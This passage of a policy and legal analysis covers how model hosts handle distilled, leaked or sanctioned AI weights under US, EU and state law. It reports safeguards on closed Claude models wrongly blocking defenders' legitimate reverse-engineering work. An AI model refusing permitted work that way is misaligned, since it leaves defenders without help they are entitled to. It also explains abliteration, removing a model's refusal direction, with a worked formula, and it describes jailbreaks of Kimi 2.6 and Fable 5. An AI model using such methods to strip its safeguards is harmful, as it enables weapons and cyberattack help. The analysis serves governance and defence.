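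The public list would name people and companies. Neither bill lists models, so a host could not search the list for a file's digest or learn from it which of a company's models came from extraction. S. 5252 as introduced also places no duty on hosts by name and does not require them to screen uploads, trace distilled models or remove anything. Its category of "fraudulent account network provider" covers only foreign persons who knowingly supply forbidden access to a closed model, which is different from hosting a finished one. The bill would still affect American hosts because export rules and sanctions apply to everyone who deals with a listed company.

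Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283 on 22 April, and Just Security noted that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the draft language lawmakers circulated for the defence bill in November included provisions from S. 5252. By 4 December, congressional leaders had approved three bills on chips for inclusion, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. S. 5252 was not among them, though the final text had not yet come out. Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

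H.R. 10670 would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An inference host with federal customers would then have to know which of its services used such models, even where hosting them remained lawful. A bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

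### Whether an Entity List designation would force a host to remove a model

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on exports. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by those rules needs a licence, which Commerce often refuses. The restriction applies to what goes to the company. Downloading a model the company has published sends it nothing, so adding Kimi K3's developer to the list would not by itself require a host to delete the model.

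The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu continued to publish its GLM models on Hugging Face, and American inference hosts, including Cerebras and Together AI, offered them. In practice, then, a designation has not worked as an order to remove models, although the hosts' conduct does not prove that every arrangement was lawful.

A listing would still create legal risk and extra work for hosts. An engineer at an inference host could make an unlicensed export by sending the developer unpublished code to fix a fault in the model, and a repository host could do so by letting the developer download a customer's private software. Just Security expects cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms with commercial ties to listed companies to face substantial screening work. Some would probably make a business decision to drop the models rather than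 do that work.

Blocking sanctions prohibit US persons from providing services to a blocked company or dealing in any property in which it has an interest. The President imposes these sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. Civil liability does not depend on fault, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

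| What the host does | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Serves open weights it already has | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Downloads a newly published model | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Pays the developer for a licence or shares revenue with it | Not barred by the listing alone | Prohibited |
| Gives the developer an account for publishing models | Usually allowed | Probably prohibited as a service |
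| Sends it unpublished code or technical help | May need a licence | Prohibited |
| Rents machines to it | Depends on separate rules about computing power | Prohibited |

The first two rows depend on whether the developer keeps an interest in weights it has given away, which is unclear. If copyright protects the weights, the developer owns the copyright and licenses every user, which looks like a continuing interest in property. Kimi K2's licence also requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Without copyright protection, a host with a free copy can argue that the developer has no property left in it.

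*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) helps the host. OFAC had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the origin of cryptocurrency, along with programs on a public network that nobody could alter or remove. The Fifth Circuit held that those programs were not property under IEEPA because no one could own them or keep others from using them. Published weights are similar because the developer cannot recall them. But a developer that has attached licence terms claims more control than anyone had over the Tornado Cash programs. Other circuits also do not have to follow the ruling.

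### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not allow the President to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers any format or medium, and its listed examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs and artworks. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on it to stop the government from removing TikTok from American app stores, because the ban would indirectly have restricted the videos and messages users exchanged.

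A host could argue that a file of published weights is information. The list of examples is open-ended, and a finished model meets OFAC's usual condition that the material already exist in full when the transaction takes place. A version that the developer trained to a customer's order would not meet it.

The government would answer that people use weights to operate a machine and do not read or watch them. OFAC's regulations for some sanctions programmes exclude exports of software covered by the export rules from the exemption. This suggests how OFAC might treat a model, although a host that brings in a foreign model is importing. The exemption also covers only import and export, so it fits a repository host that receives the file from China better than an inference host that sells answers to customers in Ohio. No court appears to have applied it to model weights, and the argument seems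 reasonable but too risky to build a business on.

S. 5252 does not mention the exemption. Its own exceptions cover food, medicine, humanitarian aid and authorised intelligence, law enforcement or national security activities. But the bill directs the President to block property "pursuant to" IEEPA, and the natural reading is that IEEPA's limits also apply. A government lawyer could reply that the bill's order to block "all transactions" includes exempt ones. Congress could settle whether hosts should keep or remove published models with one sentence in the bill. The exemption also does not restrict the Entity List, which rests on a different statute.

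### Export controls on closed weights and leaked copies

Weights that an American developer keeps private are subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even if no special control applies to them. Sending them to Iran or to a company on the Entity List can require a licence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that created a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced closed weights, those of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

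The controls of June 2026 applied to two named models. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain abilities like those of Mythos, the less restricted version. Anthropic had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees. Export law can apply to people inside the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's country. Anthropic called the bypass method "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

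NDTV Profit reports that the suspension covered partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock as well as Anthropic's own service. An inference host can therefore lose access to a lawful closed model overnight because of a restriction on the model's developer. Commerce let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected organisations in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Open weights are generally exempt from the export regulations, which do not apply to software that someone has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on an open website. Some encryption software is still covered. If Meta publishes a model for anyone to download and share, a repository host generally does not need an export licence to distribute it abroad.

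It is harder to tell whether export controls apply to leaked weights. A host might argue that the weights are publicly available, regardless of how they got there. But the developer never lifted its restrictions on sharing them, and it would be odd if a thief could end export control by posting the file. The Commerce Department would almost certainly reject the host's argument while the leak was recent. Once thousands of people had shared the weights for a year, enforcing a licence requirement would have little purpose, but it is unclear from the rule's wording whether the control would end.

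A host that knows about a leak could also violate one of the regulations' general prohibitions. It bars anyone from selling, storing, using or transferring a covered item that has been or will be exported, if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Suppose someone had stolen Fable 5's weights on 20 June, while the controls were in force, and sent them abroad without a licence. An inference host that obtained a copy and knew this history could violate the prohibition just by running the model. Lifting the controls ten days later would not have erased the earlier violation.

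None of these rules applies to a foreign model merely because its maker distilled an American one. The distilled model's weights are new, and the regulations cover a foreign product only if it contains enough controlled American content or comes directly from specified American technology. A lawyer could try to extend the second condition to answers from a closed model, but Commerce would probably need a new rule.

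The Commerce Department has instead restricted Chinese developers' access to computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires operators to get a licence before providing large amounts of it from data centres outside the United States to companies headquartered in China or other restricted places. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times. Operators that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule affects a compute host in Malaysia that rents machines to Moonshot for training, but not an inference host in California that runs Kimi K3 for American customers.

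EU and UK export controls also exempt software in the public domain, which they define in similar terms. The EU and the UK can both freeze a listed company's assets and forbid people from making funds or economic resources available to it. Neither appears to have proposed a sanctions list for model extraction, so the American bills would mainly affect European hosts with American staff, customers or banks.

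### The case for and against restricting distilled models

Just Security argues that private defences cannot change the incentives for extraction, so it calls for escalating measures, starting with the Entity List. Extraction brings a Chinese developer large benefits and few drawbacks, and only the government can add serious ones. Capabilities taken from American models may also reach China's military without the original developer's safeguards. On this view, a host that earns money from such a model helps to reward the extraction.

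The argument's strength depends on how well private defences work, and the recent evidence is mixed. The Reuters sources said these defences had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship and had slowed Moonshot, without any sanctions in force. But according to the same report, Moonshot moved on to Google's and Meta's models, as one would expect if each developer can protect only itself.

Companies that use open weights can object that the developer has already published the model, so removing it from American hosts would not stop people elsewhere from using it. American companies that had built on it, as Cursor did on Kimi, would have to rebuild their products or seek a licence. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines also sends the Chinese developer no data or money. Industry groups have objected in particular to the burden on cloud providers. Just Security accepts that these concerns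 are legitimate and that restrictions on named companies cannot easily stop extracted capabilities from spreading through open releases.

Blocking payments and commercial partnerships would put pressure on the developer, while removing free downloads would mainly affect its users, though it might also do some harm to the developer's reputation and future business. OFAC could block the payments and partnerships without removing the downloads. It could issue a general licence, a standing permission for a type of transaction, that lets hosts keep serving weights published before a designation, while still forbidding new contracts and payments.

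The House bill's optional sanctions leave more room for bargaining than the Senate bill's mandatory ones. Just Security argues for optional sanctions because the President can postpone them, or drop them if a developer stops its extraction and makes verifiable commitments. The Senate bill, S. 5252, would start with mandatory sanctions and require a certification to Congress for each waiver. Mandatory sanctions would at least be predictable for a host. If the government identified Moonshot, the host would know that blocking was due and could use the time before it took effect to end its contracts and ask OFAC about the weights.

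## Safety duties of a host that finds an unlawfully obtained model

Copyright, trade secret law and sanctions protect owners and governments. A leaked model can also harm people who have no claim to it, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with its help. A host that finds one therefore has to assess the model's dangers as well as determine who owns it.

### What a closed model loses when it leaks

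The developer of a closed model protects it in several ways, and only one of them is part of the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it works | Does a leaked copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Yes, until someone removes them |
| Filters on questions and answers | In separate software on the developer's servers | No |
| Standing instructions that software adds to each request | On the developer's servers | No |
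| Limits and bans on accounts | In the developer's account system | No |
| Monitoring for misuse | In the developer's logs | No |
| Correction or withdrawal of the model | On the developer's servers | No |

Anthropic was able to ban accounts that used Claude in ways that might help biological weapons development only because their requests passed through its own system. It also reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen the safeguards, according to CBS News.

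An inference host that runs a leaked copy could add filters, bans and monitoring, but it would not know which questions bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. It may also keep no record of what customers ask, as was the case at Prime Intellect when an intruder swapped its model. Once someone has downloaded the files from a repository host, nobody can add these protections without that person's cooperation.

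A leak can be riskier than the open release of an equally capable model. A developer that plans to publish its weights can first test them without filters or refusals, and withhold them if the results are bad. The developer of a closed model may have sold access only because it could rely on its filters.

### How easily refusals come off

Andrew Arditi and colleagues laid the scientific basis for abliteration in 2024, when they found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. As a model reads a request, each layer represents it as a list of numbers, x. The researchers averaged these lists over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a "refusal direction", r. Someone who wants to stop the refusals removes that direction from x:

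new x = x − (r·x) r

Suppose x has only two numbers, (5, 10), and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then r·x is 11, and the new x is (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8), or (−1.6, 1.2). Its product with r is 0, so no refusal signal remains. Applying the same correction to the weights makes the change permanent. The method needs a few hundred example requests and no further training.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that removing safety restrictions still works on much more capable models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that when Anthropic tested Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. An uploader called Audnai claims that another altered version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The two figures come from different tests, and both sources have an interest in the results,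 since Anthropic competes with Zhipu and Audnai is promoting the model.

Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, so the danger depends on what it could already do. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. A leaked model that succeeded much more often would give attackers a capability they could not already download.

People can also bypass a model's refusals without changing its weights. The security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and getting it to respond as if it were in a safe testing environment. CBS News reports that the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, and wrote the instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions. The process took a week. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and the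 model's answers may not have been correct. The developer of a closed model could close the account if it noticed such an exchange, but Moonshot cannot detect one when the model runs on somebody else's machine.

### How Hugging Face has applied its own policy

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The policy does not clearly cover these models, because someone can remove a model's refusals without designing it for attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, says the process just turns a model into "an answering machine".

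In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later the same account still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which required users to accept conditions. Other models advertised for attacks also remained, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). The model's advertised purpose may therefore not explain its removal. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model advertised for attacks and not others.

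Hugging Face had been similarly inconsistent a year earlier about models that generate images of real people. The rival site Civitai banned these models in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Many of the models had been used to make sexual images without consent. The uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed what each one was.

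Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent the company links to the models it had found for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some but left others online, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

The record gives little reason to expect Hugging Face to discover a leak on its own, particularly if the uploader chooses an inconspicuous name. However, none of these models was a leaked closed model, and the company might act faster if a major developer complained.

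### When a host becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

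A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. A repository host that stores a stranger's upload does not fit this definition. Companies that build a model into their own product are at greater risk of being treated as providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover these companies. The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

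Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains who counts as a model's provider when another company builds the model into a product. If an American developer licenses a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a legal assistant and sells the assistant in France, the developer is normally the provider of the model. But if the developer clearly excluded this use, the Canadian company becomes the provider of both the model and the assistant.

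A leak differs from this example because the developer did not supply the model to the company using it. But a developer that has never released a model has done even less to put it on the EU market than one that sells it elsewhere and forbids European use. The Commission would probably treat a company that builds the leaked model into a product for European customers as the provider, since otherwise the model would have no provider. That conclusion would be stronger if the developer had explicitly prohibited all use of the model in the EU.

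| What happens | Likely provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A repository host stores a model that a user uploaded | Not the host |
| An inference host serves a leaked copy of a model that the developer already sells in the EU | The developer, though the host is responsible for any AI system it builds with the copy |
| A company sells a product in the EU containing a leaked model that the developer never offered there | Probably the company |
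| An inference host sells bare API access in the EU to such a model | Unclear, because the host has not built it into a system, but the same reasoning could apply |
| A company retrains a model with more than a third of the original computing power | The company, for the modified model |

The guidelines set the threshold in the last row. Abliteration uses far too little computing power to reach it, so removing a model's refusals does not by itself make the uploader a provider.

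A company that becomes the provider of a leaked model would be unable to comply with a provider's duties, because it would have to summarise training content it has no record of and describe a training process it did not carry out. Its only safe option would be to stop offering the model in the EU.

Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A message in the repository's discussion describing a planned attack could meet that test, but the presence of stolen weights alone usually would not.

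### California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In the same wording, all three count "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone steals a frontier model and posts it on a repository host, the theft is not a reportable incident on this ground until it causes a death or injury.

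| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | The frontier developer | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
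| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Can a host report voluntarily? | Yes, as a member of the public | Yes, as a member of the public | Yes, as a member of the public |

The wording and deadlines come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final New York text published by the State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* give the dates for New York and Illinois.

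The bill originally introduced in the New York State Assembly was broader than the final law. It covered theft, inadvertent release and escape of model weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. It also covered models distilled from frontier models. The final law has neither provision. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models is closer to the original bill, because developers who follow it must report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

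In all three states, a frontier developer is a person who trained the model or started its training, so a host that only stores or runs the model is not one. Hosts routinely "deploy" models, which means making them available to others, but the reporting and publication duties apply only to developers. Lightly retraining a leaked model does not make someone a frontier developer in California or New York, because the person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The Illinois wording is slightly less clear on this.

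The better reading of New York's law is that its disclosure requirement does not apply to hosts. The law lets the state's AI office act against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without a required disclosure statement. Read alone, this clause could cover an inference host serving leaked weights, but the same section requires only large frontier developers, with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, to file a statement.

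After a leak, the developer must report incidents even though the host has most of the information. New York's governor recognised part of this problem when she signed the original Act. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its own knowledge. The host could often fill those gaps with download logs and account records, but none of the three laws requires it to. In 2024, Gorwa and Veale described model marketplaces as operating in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", and these laws leave most of it in place. The UK has no comparable law on frontier models.

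### Negligence

Where no specific law applies, an injured person can try to sue the host for negligence. They generally have to show that the host owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury.

The first step is difficult because courts in the United States and England do not usually make people responsible for preventing a stranger's crimes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable because it had not known that people were breaking in and lighting fires. Lord Goff accepted that an owner could be liable for creating a source of danger that strangers might foreseeably set off, or for ignoring a known fire risk. A host that has received a credible warning about a dangerous model is closer to those exceptions than one that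 has had no warning.

American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, and its size, L. The defendant is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose blocking a model for two days costs its lawful users $20,000, and the model could contribute to an attack causing $50 million of damage. If the chance of this in those two days is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $50,000, which exceeds the cost of blocking, so the host should block the model. At one in 10,000, the expected harm is $5,000 and the formula does not require blocking. Nobody can estimate such probabilities accurately for a new model, so a court would probably look at how specific the warning was and how easily the host could have acted.

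Causation is another obstacle. If the attacker could have downloaded the same weights elsewhere, the host can argue that removing its copy would not have prevented the attack. That argument could fail if the host's logs show that the attacker used the host's copy before any other was available.

Section 230 also blocks many American negligence claims about users' uploads. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman sued Yahoo over fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred her negligence claim, but not a claim based on an employee's alleged promise to remove the profiles. A repository host that tells a developer or a victim it will take a model down should therefore keep that promise. An inference host has less protection because it generates the harmful answer itself.

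### The case for a wider duty

Hosts have few specific safety duties, but there is a good argument that they should have more:

1. After a leak, the developer cannot block the model, ban its users or correct it.
2. The host can stop further access through its own service, often within minutes.
3. Stopping access for a short time costs little, and the host can reverse it.
4. If the model can help people cause mass casualties or major cyberattacks, the harm from waiting may be very large and irreversible.
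5. The host should therefore have a duty to act on credible evidence of a leak, even when it has no liability to the developer.

The fourth step does not apply to every leak. An old model weaker than current open ones adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. A wider duty would make most sense for models that are clearly more dangerous than anything already public.

Safety restrictions can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on closed Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's attempts to reverse engineer the attack as an exploit attempt and blocked them. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need capable models. Anthropic's chief executive,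 Dario Amodei, disputed their claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Defenders' need for capable models is a good reason not to treat every model without refusals as contraband, but it does not justify distributing stolen weights, since defenders can use models whose developers chose to publish them.

Removing a model can make it harder to find, although a common objection is that removal achieves nothing because copies remain on BitTorrent. The Civitai case gives some support to this objection. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found about a tenth of that number on Hugging Face within a few months, but people needed a special index to find them. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from unrestricted distribution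 on a mass scale.

The largest models are also hard to use without a host. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, so running it quickly takes at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such equipment, so someone who gets the files through BitTorrent would usually have to rent it from a compute host. Hosts can therefore still limit the model's use after the files have spread, by refusing to run it or to rent out chips for it. This argument is much weaker for smaller models such as miqu.

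Wrongful removal is the more serious objection. Stability AI withdrew its complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5 within hours. Even an accurate matching test can produce more false alarms than true ones on a large site, and a competitor could invent a safety emergency to take a rival's model offline during its launch. A duty to restrict access briefly and investigate would cause much less damage in these cases than a duty to delete, especially if the restriction ended automatically unless the host found good evidence.

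### From alert to outcome

No law prescribes a full procedure for handling a suspected leak. The following example shows how a careful host might address both its legal and safety concerns.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model with 400 billion weights but has never released the weights. A security researcher tells a repository host that a day-old account has uploaded the model as "test-400b". The files take up 800 gigabytes, and 310 people have downloaded at least some of them. The host also offers to run any uploaded model on its own machines.

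1. **Restrict access.** By 9.40, staff have made the repository private and stopped the host's machines from running the model. They tell the uploader why and ask for an explanation. An anonymous rumour would not normally justify this, but very few people could have trained a model of this size, and the account has no history.

2. **Preserve evidence.** The host keeps a sealed copy of the files, their digests, the repository page, the uploader's account details and the download log. Only a few employees can open the copy, because it may be both a trade secret and dangerous. The logs contain personal data, so the host sets a date for deleting them.

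3. **Contact the developer.** Staff use the security address on the developer's own website and ignore any contact details in the repository. They send the digests and ask whether the model is the developer's, whether anyone has permission to publish it, and what its safety tests found.

4. **Test the claim.** The developer returns a list of digests for the model's 1,140 tensors, and 1,131 match. This alone does not prove ownership, because any of the 310 downloaders could have calculated the same list. The developer therefore supplies a signed and dated record of the digests from three months before the upload. If it had no such record, an independent tester could compare the upload's answers with those of the developer's paid service.

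5. **Assess the danger.** The host reads the developer's published risk assessment, which SB 53 requires from large developers when they deploy a frontier model. It then runs the upload on a machine with no internet connection. The upload answers requests that the paid service refuses, which suggests that someone changed the other nine tensors to remove refusals. The developer's tests had found that the model could write exploits much more reliably than any open model.

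6. **Notify the authorities.** The host and the developer report the theft to the police. None of the three state laws requires the host to file a report, but it could do so voluntarily if the theft had led to an injury. Evidence of a planned attack would make the matter urgent and could trigger Article 18 of the Digital Services Act.

7. **Decide.** On Wednesday afternoon, a manager who did not handle the original report reviews the evidence and decides to keep the model offline. The manager records the reasons, including the options the host rejected.

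8. **Hear the uploader.** The host sends the uploader its reasons and allows 14 days for an appeal to another reviewer. The uploader does not reply. A licence from the developer or proof of independent training would have reopened the case.

9. **Trace derived models.** The host searches its other repositories for the tensor digests and for model cards that name "test-400b" as the base model. It finds two altered copies and blocks them. A fingerprint test also flags three models that share an older open ancestor with the leak. Those uploaders had lawful access to the ancestor and their models predate the leak, so the host leaves them online.

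The host cannot recall the 310 downloads, but it can give the police the relevant records through the proper legal process and warn other hosts about the digests.

If the developer had replied on Tuesday evening that the uploader was a research partner with permission to publish, the host would have restored the repository after about ten hours. A note on the model card about the permission could then have kept the next reviewer from repeating the mistake.

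Many cases will be less clear than this one. The host then has to balance the strength of the claim against the possible harm:

| | Little danger beyond existing open models | Serious additional danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of a leak | Leave the model online and ask for more evidence | Restrict it for a few days while an independent tester checks the claim |
| Strong evidence of a leak | Take it offline and follow the usual legal procedures | Take it offline at once and alert the authorities and other hosts |

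A lawfully obtained model can also turn out to be dangerous. The host would then have to decide what to do with it under its content policy, because the developer's permission does not make the model safe.

### Shared lists of leaked models

The warning to other hosts would work better if they shared a common list of leaked models. Online platforms already share hashes of known child abuse images and terrorist material, but no similar list for leaked models appears to exist.

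The Civitai case suggests that a list of file digests could catch many careless uploads. Researchers at the University of Zurich had recorded the SHA-256 digest of each deleted model, and the archive website let people use those digests to find copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have found unaltered copies, whatever their names, by comparing Civitai's digests with those of its own files.

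Hashes miss altered files, so a list of hashes would be most useful in the first hours after a leak, before people compress or merge the model. Fingerprints could catch more of the later copies, but someone would have to review the matches.

A public list of leaked digests could help people recognise stolen weights, much as the archive website worked as a search engine for banned models. Hosts could avoid this by sending their digests to a central operator, which would tell them only about matches.

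The list's operator would need rules on who can add an entry. A developer should have to prove that it held the files before the leak, and an uploader should be able to contest the entry at every host through one appeal. Otherwise, one false claim could remove a model from every host. Entries also need a status and a date. A list containing NovelAI's oldest anime model would have needed an update when NovelAI published that model in 2024.

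When a file matches the list, the host should temporarily restrict it and check it rather than delete it automatically. The host might have permission that the list's operator does not know about, or the file might be evidence that a customer is storing for an investigation.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Compute hosts are harder to include because they do not normally look at customers' files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI using cloud providers as intermediaries, which would secure models and infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

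Enforcement is the easiest of these to apply to leaked weights. If the police or a developer with good evidence identifies a rented machine running a stolen model, the provider can suspend it and preserve the disk. Record-keeping would help investigators find out who rented the machine and when, but both enforcement and record-keeping depend on someone other than the provider discovering the leak.

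A provider can often tell from chip usage whether a customer is training or running a model, but two models of the same size look much alike from outside. To recognise a particular leaked model, the provider would have to inspect the customer's files, despite the privacy problems, or have the customer's hardware certify a digest of them.

A narrow rule would be easier to justify than a general duty to inspect. A provider could require a certified digest only from customers renting enough chips to run the largest models, and compare it with the shared list without seeing the files. Smaller customers would keep their privacy, and a thief who altered the file to avoid the list would at least have to lie about its origin. But the main providers would have to adopt the rule together, since a thief could otherwise rent from one that didn't require a digest.

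In a related proposal, Gorwa and Veale want repository hosts to build up the staff and expertise to act as a careful, fair and proportionate point of access for regulators. Hugging Face's unexplained decisions about abliterated models suggest that it would need to start by giving reasons. Unless a host explains why it removed a model, a regulator or court cannot judge whether it removed the right one.
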